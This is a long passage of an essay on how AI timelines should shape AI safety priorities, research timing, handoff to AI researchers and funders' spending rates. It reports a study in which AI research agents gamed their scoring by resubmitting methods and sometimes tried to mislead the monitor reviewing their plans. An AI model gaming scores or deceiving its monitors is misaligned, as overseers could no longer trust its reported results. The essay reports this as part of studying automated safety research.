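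The advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes almost entirely from the last two rows. If only the first two rows counted, the future would be worth 4% more in 2035 than in 2027 on Taylor's numbers and 6% more on MacAskill's. A reader who thinks most of what matters is that civilisation survives and avoids rule by a tiny group could therefore treat the two dates as about equal.

### The break-even rule

The ratio of the multipliers is how much more a team would have to reduce takeover risk in the earlier scenario to do as much good, given that the future it would save is less valuable. The ratio is 0.27/0.21, or 1.29, using Taylor's published figures and 0.068/0.044, or 1.54, using MacAskill's. So a team should prefer to work on 2027 if it could reduce the risk by at least 29% more than in 2035 on Taylor's figures, or 54% more on MacAskill's. A team that could cut the risk by either 1.4 percentage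 points in 2027 or 1 point in 2035 should choose 2027 on Taylor's figures and 2035 on MacAskill's.

This rule compares only leverage. If the team also thought AI was twice as likely to arrive around 2035 as around 2027, both thresholds for cutting the risk in 2027 would double, to about 2.6 and 3.1 points.

Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start at once do meet the bar for 2027. In a short scenario, the field would probably lack skilled people more than money, because there would be too little time to train many new researchers. Funders would find it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before 2027, but by 2035 there would be more organisations to fund, and perhaps a long period in which funders could pay for AI systems to do safety research. Taylor and MacAskill therefore suggest that funders who want to prevent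 takeover focus on scenarios closer to 2035. They think work against takeover has the highest leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years, with the leverage of direct work highest towards the early end and that of funding towards the late end.

When they wrote this, the end of 2027 was almost two years away. A researcher who starts late in 2026 has little more than a year, which is enough for the monitoring tool but not for most research that begins with hiring. The requirement that work can start at once is therefore much stricter now.

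For work on improving the future after takeover is avoided, Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on long timelines, such as 2045, mainly because humanity is more likely to avoid takeover if it has longer to prepare. Against this, Taylor and MacAskill mention that today's AI may be unusually easy to make safe because it learns human values from human text, and a later kind of AI might not. They can't tell whether improving the future would be easier or harder later, since the field would understand more but might have less influence over whoever builds the AI.

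The argument for working on 2045 is much stronger for people who think takeover is likely, as it was on the logistic curve. Because the chance of avoiding takeover can't exceed 100%, someone who puts it at 80% in the 2027 scenario could gain at most a factor of 1.25 by aiming later, and losing a quarter of their influence over AI developers would more than cancel that. Someone who puts it at 20% could gain up to a factor of five.

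### Doubts and rival estimates

Taylor and MacAskill have little confidence in their own numbers and call many of them "illegible guesses". Before doing the exercise, they thought the future would probably be more valuable if AI came late, because a world that gets AI in 2027 seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds mainly because they had not fully appreciated how much more likely China is to lead on longer timelines. They also say that a slightly different model, or the same estimates made on another day, could easily have ranked the short scenario first. They want readers to take from the Forethought note its method, which counts the value of the future as well as the reduction in risk.

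One reader who commented on the note thought the field gives medium and long timelines much too little attention, perhaps because of social pressure. The commenter on Ord's essay who favours short timelines disagrees. This commenter calls the argument about trajectory impact the most sympathetic counterargument, but doubts both that a large share of the field's work should go towards improving the future and that such work has more leverage when AI arrives late.

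A more recent estimate strongly favours early work. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026), a post in the newsletter of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), starts from when the most important decisions about AI will happen, rather than when AI reaches some level of ability. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had endorsed rough figures for this in conversation: 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. tlevin then multiplies the first period's share by three, because the problem is more neglected and easier to target now, and divides the last period's share by three. After rescaling to total 100%, the shares are 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

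tlevin tries this out on someone considering a two-year master's degree that would make them 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. Without the leverage weights, the degree wins narrowly, by about 63 points of importance to 60. With them, it loses by 61 to 87. The factor of three is not essential to this result, since any factor above 1.2 for the years before 2029 would make skipping the degree the better choice.

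The weights come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and tlevin says they are quite possibly totally wrong. If the factor of three refers only to how much risk a person can reduce, someone who accepts the Forethought multipliers should lower it to about two, because the future rescued in 2027 is worth less under those multipliers.

For the team of ten, the factor matters most in the choice between the monitoring tool and the five-year programme, since only the tool could be running before 2029. This comparison assumes the tool would be useful until January 2033 and the programme's results from then on. If leverage is equal at every date, Kokotajlo's March figures imply a 63% chance that the tool would be useful when AI arrives and a 37% chance that the programme would be. To match the tool, the programme would then have to be worth 1.7 times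 as much when useful. If tlevin's weights are applied to the same arrival dates, it would have to be worth 5.7 times as much.

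## Which research must start early and which can be left for later or for AI systems

Instead of choosing between the monitoring tool and the five-year programme, the team could build the tool first and start the programme afterwards. It could also do the first part of the programme itself and leave the rest for AI systems. Either plan delays some of the work, and how much the team loses by waiting differs greatly from one kind of work to another.

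### When an hour of work is worth most

In his July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord asked when an hour of work against a distant danger does the most good. He gave one general reason to work later and four reasons to do particular kinds of work earlier.

The reason to work later is nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer, and who might then learn that another part of AI mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have solved her problem anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. Nobody could blame her for not knowing, but she took more risk than necessary by starting so early. This could easily have happened to people who started in 2014. Today's leading systems learn first from human text,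 and Forethought contrasts them with systems trained from scratch to win strategy games. A team that had prepared for the game-playing kind would probably have had to throw away much of its work.

Course setting means finding out that an organisation or field is heading in the wrong direction and redirecting it. The earlier this happens, the more work benefits. Suppose a safety organisation with ten researchers finds that it would achieve 20% more by moving them from one problem to another. It would gain the equivalent of 20 researcher-years of work if it moved them ten years before transformative AI arrives, but only four if it moved them two years before.

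Self-improvement works in much the same way. Ord uses the term for lasting gains in ability that take little effort to keep up, such as a degree, better time management, or political influence. A safety researcher who learns early to direct AI agents well has more years to use the skill. For organisations, Ord thought becoming less likely to collapse was a particularly important form of self-improvement.

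Growth means using labour now to have more of it later. An investor who earns a few percent a year can pay for twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruitment can grow faster than that, and Ord thought an extra hour spent building a movement early could very well produce a hundred extra hours later. A safety researcher who mentors newcomers contributes to this growth if some of them go on to mentor others. Growth slows once most of the people who are easy to reach have joined, and growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

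The last reason to start early is serial depth, which means that some work consists of stages that must be done in order. A method for telling what goals an AI system has might need a theory, then tests on small models, tests on large ones, and finally a company willing to use it. Ten teams couldn't get through those stages in a tenth of the time. But Ord was less certain of this reason than of the others. The examples he knew from business involved timescales of a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how the benefit of starting early compared with the risk of working on the wrong problem.

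He concluded that people should spend more of the following decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the research on specific dangers for the decades after that. He thought it quite plausible that research on specific dangers done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value, though both figures are guesses. He also allowed for some early research on specific dangers, because it can show whether a danger is real and win academic respect, and because a movement that stays abstract for too long struggles to keep going.

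Ord's advice depended on when he expected the risk from AI to arrive. He relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, so he expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038. The definitions differ, but the expected date has hardly moved in twelve years, while the time remaining has fallen by more than half. Someone who accepted the whole argument in 2014 should therefore be doing much more direct research today.

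Growth also has less time to compound. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10% to 25% a year. At 25%, one hour of work put into growth takes about 21 years to become a hundred hours. By 2038, an hour put in now would have become about twelve hours at 25% and only three at 10%, which is still a good return but far less than a hundred.

### Whether work for long timelines can wait

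People who focus on short timelines often argue that a team should do short-term work first and turn to long-term work later if there is time. They reason that only work done now can help if transformative AI arrives soon. If it arrives late, there will still be time for the long-term work, and people will know more by then.

This argument doesn't require believing that AI will probably arrive soon. A team that gives transformative AI only a 20% chance of arriving within three years could spend those years preparing for it, and four times out of five it would lose only those three years. Nearsightedness also supports part of the argument, since it is a reason to postpone research on a danger that may turn out to be far off.

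Even for ordinary research, though, a four-year delay loses about a third of the expected value. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, a programme due in January 2033 has a 37% chance of being in time, and putting it off by four years lowers that to 24%. The team might accept this in return for a useful tool and a clearer view of the problem. But the same argument will apply again after the first tool, and a team that accepts it every time will keep building tools and never start the research programme.

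Delay does much more harm to work whose benefits grow over time. Forethought accepts that much of the work aimed at early arrival would also be useful later, but denies that all long-timeline work can be "costlessly deferred". Outreach to students is an example. Someone who becomes interested in AI safety at 17 in 2026 will be 36 in 2045. If the outreach starts in 2036 instead, its first recruits will be 26 in 2045, and extra funding cannot make up the ten-year difference. Delay also leaves a community smaller. If it would have grown by 10–25% a year, starting five years later leaves it with between a third and three-fifths of the members it would otherwise have had, until growth levels off.

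How long serial research can wait depends on how much of it other people, or AI systems, could speed up. As a rough formula:

$$T = S + \frac{W}{k}$$

Here T is how long the project takes, S is the time taken by steps that nobody can speed up, W is how long the rest would take at today's pace, and k is how many times faster the rest goes with more staff or better AI. Suppose that two of the programme's five years go on hiring, winning the trust of an AI company and waiting for it to adopt the results, and the other three on experiments and analysis. If AI makes the experiments and analysis ten times faster, the programme takes 2.3 years. But if students need 12 of the new field's 15 years to become senior, the same speed-up only shortens the total to 12.3 years.

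If the team knew that transformative AI would arrive at the start of 2040, it would have to found the field by the autumn of 2027. It could start the programme as late as 2037 if the tenfold speed-up had come by then, but otherwise it would have to start by the beginning of 2035. These splits are invented, but a real team could probably estimate its own more easily than it could improve its forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.

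Theoretical work doesn't always have a larger S than practical work. A theorist's insights may have to come in sequence, but AI systems might go through the sequence faster than people do. Some practical work can't be hurried at all. One reader of *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* gave the example of research on ageing, much of which consists of collecting data about slow processes. An AI system might analyse twenty years of records in an afternoon, but only if somebody had started keeping them twenty years earlier. A safety team that wants to know how people's trust in AI changes over a decade has the same problem.

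### Handing unfinished research to AI systems

People may not need to finish a line of research themselves if AI systems can take it over, a step known as handoff. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov argues that this makes it reasonable to work on problems that people alone would need decades to solve. Once AI systems can do research, someone will have to decide what they work on, and the easiest directions to choose will be those that people have already described clearly. Even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda could therefore help to direct them. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what was worth doing.

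Nesov's argument applies even if transformative AI is almost certain to arrive soon. He mainly means it for decision theory and agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make choices. Research on how to control today's models, or on what happens inside them, may well be useful within a few years, so the case for it depends less on his argument. David Manheim strongly agreed and added that superintelligence might take a long time even if an early form of general AI came soon, and that making the early systems safe wouldn't necessarily solve the problems of the later ones.

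Nikola Jurkovic replied that a team preparing research for AI systems should have different priorities from a team that expects to finish the work itself, because it has to make sure that the AI systems will actually pursue the research. Jurkovic expected the leaders of AI companies, or AI systems they trusted, to decide this, so researchers should work on their credibility and on a widely accepted account of how their research would help. Otherwise nearly all the work could be wasted. There might also be a period when AI agents are very good at carrying out research but poor at managing it. Companies would then want human experts to supervise large numbers of agents, and would be less likely to hire people without recognisable credentials or good relations with the company.

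Jurkovic also advised delaying engineering-heavy projects until engineering becomes cheap. This can conflict with the advice about credibility, because people often take a working system they can try more seriously than a theory. A team that postponed all its engineering might be unable to persuade anyone to put AI systems to work on its agenda.

John Wentworth disputed the importance of company leaders. He argued that no company is far ahead of the others, and that as long as one of them keeps selling access to models close to the best, outside researchers can use them for whatever research they like. He concluded that the skill worth building is using AI researchers well. Lucas Teixeira answered that companies control the computing power. He expected them to keep more of it for themselves once AI could automate research, and thought outside safety research might then be too slow to matter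 even if it went faster than before. Wentworth doubted that a lack of computing power would hold safety research back. Thane Ruthenis thought that companies might stop selling their best models if these became very useful for cyberattacks, or might sell them only to large customers they had vetted. He added that if progress accelerated, a model 90 days behind the best could be much worse.

Later events give both sides some support. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave research questions they had chosen to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so people outside the AI companies can direct very capable agents. But they could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, in the same way, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. A team that wants AI systems to continue its work would be wise to learn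 to use the public models and stay on good terms with at least one AI company.

The commenter Charbel-Raphaël agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory would probably be better than nothing for a future AI researcher, but estimated that short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful. He argued that such research takes time from work on present systems or on policy, and that a wrong agenda could entrench bad ideas in the AI research that follows. He also suspected motivated reasoning, since people who do long-term theory have an interest in hearing that they can carry on.

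Charbel-Raphaël and Nesov disagree less than it might seem. Let p be the chance that people finish a project in time, and m the share of its value that the unfinished work keeps because AI systems continue it. As a share of the project's full value, the expected value is then

$$p + (1-p)\,m$$

Suppose m is a tenth, in line with Charbel-Raphaël's estimate. The expected value of the five-year programme, which has a 37% chance of being in time, rises from 37% of its full value to 43%, which would rarely change a decision. For a project with only a 5% chance of being in time, it nearly triples, from 5% to 14.5%. Nesov is right, then, that handoff matters a great deal for research that people have almost no hope of finishing. But such research would still have to be about five times as valuable when finished to match a project with a 72% chance of being in time, so Charbel-Raphaël has good reason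 to be wary of it.

### What AI researchers could do in 2026

The argument for leaving research to AI systems holds only if those systems can continue work that people have started and people can trust the results. By 2026 researchers had some evidence on both points.

Two studies with authors at Anthropic tested AI agents on research that a computer could score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents to study how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it, and reported that the agents outperformed human researchers (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) then had agents try to reduce ten common failures of AI models, including deception, caving in to a user's opinions, and obeying disguised harmful requests (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*).

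For each failure, four agents first reviewed the literature. Five more, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small public model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it. The agents could read one another's results, but they could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

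The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed. If a model behaved well in 60% of cases before training and 80% after, the method had closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of scores on three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if any one benchmark showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

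On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that was not disclosed to the agents. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This took the agents an average of 6.4 hours, or 8.6 hours on the four failures where a human idea scored above zero without damaging the model.

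The comparison favoured the agents because they could learn from each attempt, while the people submitted an idea and never saw how it did. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 scored methods, which overstates their performance because some methods score well by luck. Chen and colleagues conclude more modestly that agents can supply promising methods in greater quantities than people can, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 they paid each researcher. Even that would be enough to change what a human team should spend its time on.

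Part of the study bears directly on Nesov's argument. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas made no difference. Leaving instructions for AI researchers may still be useful, because all 60 runs began with a review of research that people had already published. When the team removed the review from a run on sycophancy (caving in to users), the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They did this only once, so the difference could be chance. The agents also stayed close to what they read, and on sycophancy 98% of their methods built on one existing approach.

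Published research seems to strongly influence what AI researchers do, even when advice from an individual researcher adds nothing. This supports Nesov, but it also strengthens Charbel-Raphaël's worry about entrenching bad ideas. Rewarding originality produced one method that did much better in a behavioural test on power seeking and another that did worse on sycophancy.

A monitor also found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, mostly cases where an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight cases an agent tried to mislead the system that reviewed its plans. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

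The study covers only failures that people already know how to measure. Its first version on Anthropic's blog was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the evidence better. Some failures may appear only after an agent has been working for days. Testing each fix for these would take days instead of half an hour, so agents could try far fewer ideas.

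Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent on research with no score to improve. They gave the agent, which ran on Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about describing and controlling the personas of language models. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables doesn't match the model's assumptions. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and enough computing power for real experiments. People who had written the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

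Both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including fixing broken machines, running hundreds of experiments and compiling complete papers. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and resembled those the human researchers started with.

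The agents went wrong when those ideas ran into trouble. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, after small tests on artificial data. It spent the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that the approach could not work. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers repeatedly told them that their papers weren't good enough, both agents added caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

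Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in its own software and saw most of the same failures, so the first agent's software probably doesn't explain all of them. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Chen and colleagues were testing their own company's models. Readers therefore have reason to suspect that the first study understates what AI can do and that the second overstates it.

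The two results conflict less than their headlines suggest, since both studies relied mainly on Opus 4.8. The model could search for a fix more cheaply than people can when it had a trustworthy score and an experiment that took half an hour, but it did badly when it had to decide what would count as a fair test or whether to start again.

Neither study tests quite what Nesov proposes. A human head start matters only if AI systems are good enough to continue the research but wouldn't have found the same direction unaided. The agents working on measurable failures didn't need a human idea to start from. Those working on open questions couldn't make real progress, but Kirgis and colleagues had deliberately given them no hints about promising paths. An experiment could measure m directly by giving some agents only the question and others a year of the researchers' notes as well, including the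 failed attempts, and seeing whether the notes helped.

People would still need to know whether to trust safety research done by more capable AI systems. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated safety research could fail even if the AI systems weren't trying to sabotage it. Many of the tasks are fuzzy and hard to supervise, and both people and AI systems could miss the same systematic errors. A company might then release a dangerous system, sincerely believing it was safe. This is worse than finding no solution, because a company that knows it has no solution can decide to wait. A benchmark gives some protection against such errors, but agent foundations has nothing like one. Another reader of *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* concluded that if AI help is coming soon, researchers should concentrate on ways to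 verify an approach and on finding out early whether it can work at all.

### Five projects

The team should start the six-month monitoring tool now, because AI agents inside companies already stray from their tasks. Waiting a year for better engineering help would save a few months of work but mean a year without the tool. Waiting would also help less than it would have when Jurkovic gave his advice, because agents can already do much of the engineering.

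The team should found the new field now or give up the idea. Most of the 15 years is the time students need to become senior researchers, and neither money nor AI is likely to shorten that much. Whether the field is worth founding depends on how likely the team thinks a late arrival is. If it sees a good chance that transformative AI will take 20 years to arrive, each year of delay makes the field smaller when it is needed. A team that isn't ready to commit could start with the part that would also help if AI arrives sooner, such as mentoring people who could be doing research within a year.

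A large platform for rerunning hundreds of safety tests on every new model is a good project to postpone, as long as nobody needs it urgently. Suppose it would take 18 months today, two for agreements with companies and 16 for engineering. If engineering is four times faster in a year, the platform will then take six months, so a team that waits a year will finish on the same date as if it had started now, and will have had that year free for other work. If engineering is only twice as fast, the team will finish four months later, which may still be worthwhile.

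If a failure appears only after an AI agent has worked for several days, the team trying to reduce it should prepare the project for AI agents to take over rather than spend its time inventing fixes, because agents will probably be able to try far more of them. The agents can't start until someone has built good tests. The team should build several, since Chen and colleagues found that improvements on a single benchmark did not generalise, and it should keep at least one hidden from the agents. Finding cheap, quick measures that predict what happens in the long runs would help even more. People have to begin this work well before the agents take over, because collecting realistic examples of a rare failure takes time.

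The five-year programme on what goals a trained system has should also start now, but be planned so that the work can be handed off. The team would do the slow parts first: hiring, gaining a company's trust, and deciding what evidence would show that a method had found a system's real goals. It would publish both its failed and its promising approaches. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues abandoned their ideas quickly, so the team should also write down how large an experiment would have to be before a human or an AI could fairly conclude that an approach has failed.

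## How fast to spend money and add staff

Starting the monitoring tool, the research programme and the new field together would take more money and people than a team of ten has. Funders of such work also have to decide how much to spend this year and how much to invest for later. Spending now makes the research more likely to be ready in time, while investing lets the money grow and lets funders wait to see what kind of AI appears.

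*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a mathematical model of how fast funders should spend their AI safety capital. It tentatively concludes that together they should spend at least 5% of it each year, and in some cases up to 35%. It estimates that they were spending at most 3% at the time.

### From money to a better chance of success

In the model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI safety and can buy two things with it. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is control over how companies develop AI, for example through personal connections or new laws. Three equations describe how the stocks of money, research and influence change each year:

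$$\dot M = rM - x_R - x_I$$

$$\dot R = x_R^{\eta_R} R^{\alpha_R} - \lambda_R R$$

$$\dot I = c\,x_I^{\eta_I} I^{\alpha_I} - \lambda_I I$$

M is money, R is research and I is influence. A dot over a letter means its change per year. The funder chooses x_R and x_I, the yearly spending on research and on influence. Unspent money grows at the rate r.

The exponents η set how quickly returns diminish. With η_R at 0.3, doubling the research budget produces only 23% more research that year. The exponents α set how having more of something affects the price of the next unit, which falls if α is above zero and rises if it is below. The λ terms are decay rates, because research goes out of date and influential friends change jobs. The parameter c is how much influence a given sum buys compared with 2015. Cook guessed 0.6 for 2022 and expected it to fall eventually to 0.02, as more groups compete for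 the attention of AI developers.

| | Cook's guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $4 billion | $1–15 billion |
| Growth of money r, in 2022 | 20% a year | 5–40% |
| Growth of money r, eventually | 8.5% a year | 3–15% |
| Returns to research spending η_R | 0.3 | 0.1–0.6 |
| Returns to influence spending η_I | 0.2 | 0.1–0.5 |
| Effect of existing research α_R | 0 | −1.5 to 1 |
| Effect of existing influence α_I | 0.3 | −0.75 to 1 |
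| Decay of research λ_R | 0.03 | 0.01–0.2 |
| Decay of influence λ_I | 0.25 | 0.15–3 |

On these figures, influence loses half its value in under three years, and research in about 23 years. Cook admits that he thought about each number for at least five minutes, but sometimes no longer.

Research and influence combine into preparedness, S, which determines Q, the chance that things go well if AI arrives at that moment:

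$$S = \left(\gamma R^{\rho} + (1-\gamma) I^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l(S-S_0)}}$$

Here γ is the relative weight of research, and ρ is how easily research can replace influence (perfectly, if ρ is 1). Cook set ρ at 0.3 because he thought the problem was mainly technical but that solving it required some influence over developers. S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and l is the steepness of the curve around that point. Delaney used the same S-shaped curve to compare early and late arrival.

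The funder wants to maximise the overall chance of success:

$$U = \int_0^{\infty} Q(t)\,p(t)\,e^{-dt}\,dt$$

where p(t) is the timeline and d is a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless.

The model can also include a warning, which Cook and Corlouer call a "fire alarm", from which the funder learns exactly when AI will arrive. The funder then spends a fraction f of its remaining money at a steady rate until that date, and Q depends on the research and influence it has by the end. In the main results f is zero, so the funder spends nothing after the warning.

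### Finding the best schedule

The funder can't simply compare a few budgets, because the best amount to spend this year depends on what it will do in every later year. Cook and Corlouer use optimal control theory, which gives each stock a price at each date. The price of money, v_M, is how much U would rise if the funder had slightly more money at that date, and v_R and v_I are the same for research and influence. They put these into one expression, the Hamiltonian:

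$$H = Q\,p\,e^{-dt} + v_M \dot M + v_R \dot R + v_I \dot I$$

On the best schedule, a small change in either kind of spending leaves H unchanged. For research, this means that

$$v_M = v_R\,\eta_R\,x_R^{\eta_R-1} R^{\alpha_R}$$

In words, the last dollar spent on research must do exactly as much good as a dollar saved. If it did more, the funder should spend more that year. Similar equations describe how the prices change over time. The starting stocks are known. At the end of the period, the funder should have no money left, and more research or influence would be worthless. A computer then searches for a schedule that fits all these conditions. Cook and Corlouer warn that it may find one that is better than similar schedules but not the best overall.

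### What the model recommends

The model was run for three median arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. If AI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The table shows average yearly spending from 2022 to 2030 as a share of capital. The figures in brackets show how much better the best schedule does than spending 4% a year indefinitely.

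| | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38% better) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5% (2%) |

Funders should generally spend faster when they expect AI sooner, but difficulty matters too. If the problem is hard and AI is probably decades away, the funder should save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the success curve. If the problem is hard and AI is close, there is no time for savings to grow, so the funder should spend quickly. (Cook and Corlouer give slightly different spending rates for the hard cases elsewhere in their text. They also put the gain in the central case at about 30%, twice the figure in their own table.)

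They also report that the best schedule does 5–15% better than spending only the interest. This doesn't show that funders who live off their returns spend too slowly. With money growing at 20% a year, a funder who spends only the interest starts by spending 20% of its capital a year, which is faster than the 12% average they recommend for the central case.

Better timing also helps only modestly compared with having more money. In one test, 50% more starting capital raised U by 22%, so a better schedule raises U about as much as 10–35% more capital would.

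When Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at once, the best fixed spending rate was only 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These figures come from few samples, but they are a better guide than the table for a funder who doesn't know which of its assumptions are right. Even 4% was above the rate at which funders were spending in 2022.

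### Testing the assumptions

Cook and Corlouer's second model is closer to the position of a single team. Instead of money, the team has capacity, K, which includes people, skills and trust. It can use some of this capacity at a rate x on direct work, C, such as applying safety methods to today's systems:

$$\dot K = rK - x, \qquad \dot C = c\,x^{\eta} - \lambda_C C$$

Direct work loses half its usefulness in about 17 months, while capacity at first grows by 40% a year. If the median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2030, the model recommends using 5–10% of capacity each year on direct work. If the median is 2040 or 2050, it recommends no more than about 3%.

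In every run of this model, crunching peaks after the date when AI is most likely to arrive. It would be odd for a team to work hardest after the most dangerous year has passed, and one commenter found the result so counterintuitive that they asked whether it refuted the model.

Much of the oddity comes from using the most likely year. Cook and Corlouer fitted a lopsided curve to each timeline, and the most likely year is around 2024 on the curve with a median of 2030 and around 2027 on the curve with a median of 2040. Measured against the most likely year, a team that made its greatest effort in 2040 would be more than a decade late on the second curve.

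Growth can justify delaying a team's greatest effort. If a team's capacity grows by 20% a year and the chance of AI arriving in any given year falls by 5% a year, the team can do more good by waiting another year. Its effort should peak roughly when the value of additional direct work starts to fall as fast as capacity grows. This delay is reasonable if the team does grow, but a team that will still have ten people in 2030 should make its greatest effort much earlier.

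Another reader pointed out a more serious problem, which is that the value of a warning depends on the units of money. Cook assumed that research spending would achieve less after a warning, and represented this by lowering η_R from 0.3 to 0.05. If the funder spends $500 million a year and money is measured in millions, 500 to the power 0.3 is 6.5 and 500 to the power 0.05 is 1.4, so money achieves less after the warning, as Cook intended. In billions, 0.5 to the same powers gives 0.81 and 0.97, so money achieves more. Cook replied that the main results don't include spending after a warning. But the estimates that a six-month warning would raise U by 36% and a one-year warning by 56% do include it, so they are not a sound basis for deciding the size of a reserve.

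The model also assumes that the funder acts alone. With several funders, each has to guess what the others will do, and the same reader said he reached different conclusions when he treated the problem as a game. Cook and Corlouer think their biggest omission is research that other people would do anyway, especially if AI arrives late. The model assumes there is always another project to fund, only slightly worse than the last. Kokotajlo, who commented on the work, suspected that funders had already paid for every project worth funding, or that much faster spending could do harm, for instance by giving the community a reputation for waste.

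### Two simpler models

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, Dickens (2021) had reached lower figures with a simpler model. In the model, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing when transformative AI will arrive or how much research is needed. If the research is finished before then, the funder benefits from whatever money is left. Otherwise, everyone dies. If the median arrival date is 2050, spending peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is ten years away, spending is 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% afterwards.

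The gap is probably mainly due to how the two models value leftover money. Cook and Corlouer's funder has no use for money once AI has arrived, which gives it more reason to spend beforehand. Dickens initially made the same assumption, and spending per decade in his model was also much higher under it. A funder that cares only about AI safety should therefore give more weight to the higher figures. The ten-year steps in Dickens's model are also a serious limitation now, because some forecasters expect the whole transition to happen within one step.

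Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, dropped most of this machinery to decide how quickly to give away his own savings. If he knew the arrival date, he would give an equal amount every year until then. Because he doesn't, he divides his money between the possible dates in proportion to their probability. If AI were equally likely to arrive in five years or ten, he would give half his money at 20% a year and half at 10%. That makes 15% of the original sum in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. In general, the share to give in year T is

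$$a(T) = \sum_{t \ge T} \frac{p(t)}{t}$$

where p(t) is the chance that AI arrives in t years. With a median of seven years, this gives about 20% in the first year and less each year after that. Dickens recommends recalculating before each donation, since the mere fact that AI hasn't arrived changes the odds.

This rule ignores investment returns. A commenter thought funds betting on AI might return 50–100% a year, while Dickens usually assumes 5% and argued that investors have already priced in past success. Over three years, $10 million would grow to $11.6 million at 5% and to $34 million at 50%.

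### What a better forecast is worth

If spending depends so much on timelines, a funder might want to study them before setting a budget. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses the 2022 model to estimate the value of doing so. It considers a short timeline with a median of 2027 and a medium one with a median of 2039. For each, it calculates how much better a funder would do by switching to the right schedule after being almost certain of the wrong timeline.

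Cook's summary gives a 40% gain in U for correcting medium timelines to short ones and a 20% gain for the opposite correction, but his worked example shows roughly the reverse. If short timelines are right, switching from the schedule for medium timelines to the one for short timelines raises U from 0.178 to 0.213, a gain of 20%. If medium timelines are right, the opposite switch raises U from 0.127 to 0.172, a gain of 35%. Cook also concludes in his discussion that people already convinced of short timelines have the most to gain from checking, so he probably swapped the two figures in the summary.

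The worked example makes sense because a funder who wrongly saves money can still spend it next year, but can't recover money wrongly spent. Cook adds, however, that funders in 2022 were spending too little even for medium timelines, so someone who moved towards short timelines would have done more good than the example suggests.

Correcting the probability of the short timeline by less than ten percentage points gains almost nothing, and even a move from 40% to 60% makes little difference. A funder who gives some weight to both Ord's forecast and Kokotajlo's can therefore set a budget now and leave refining the forecast to others.

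### Spending in 2026

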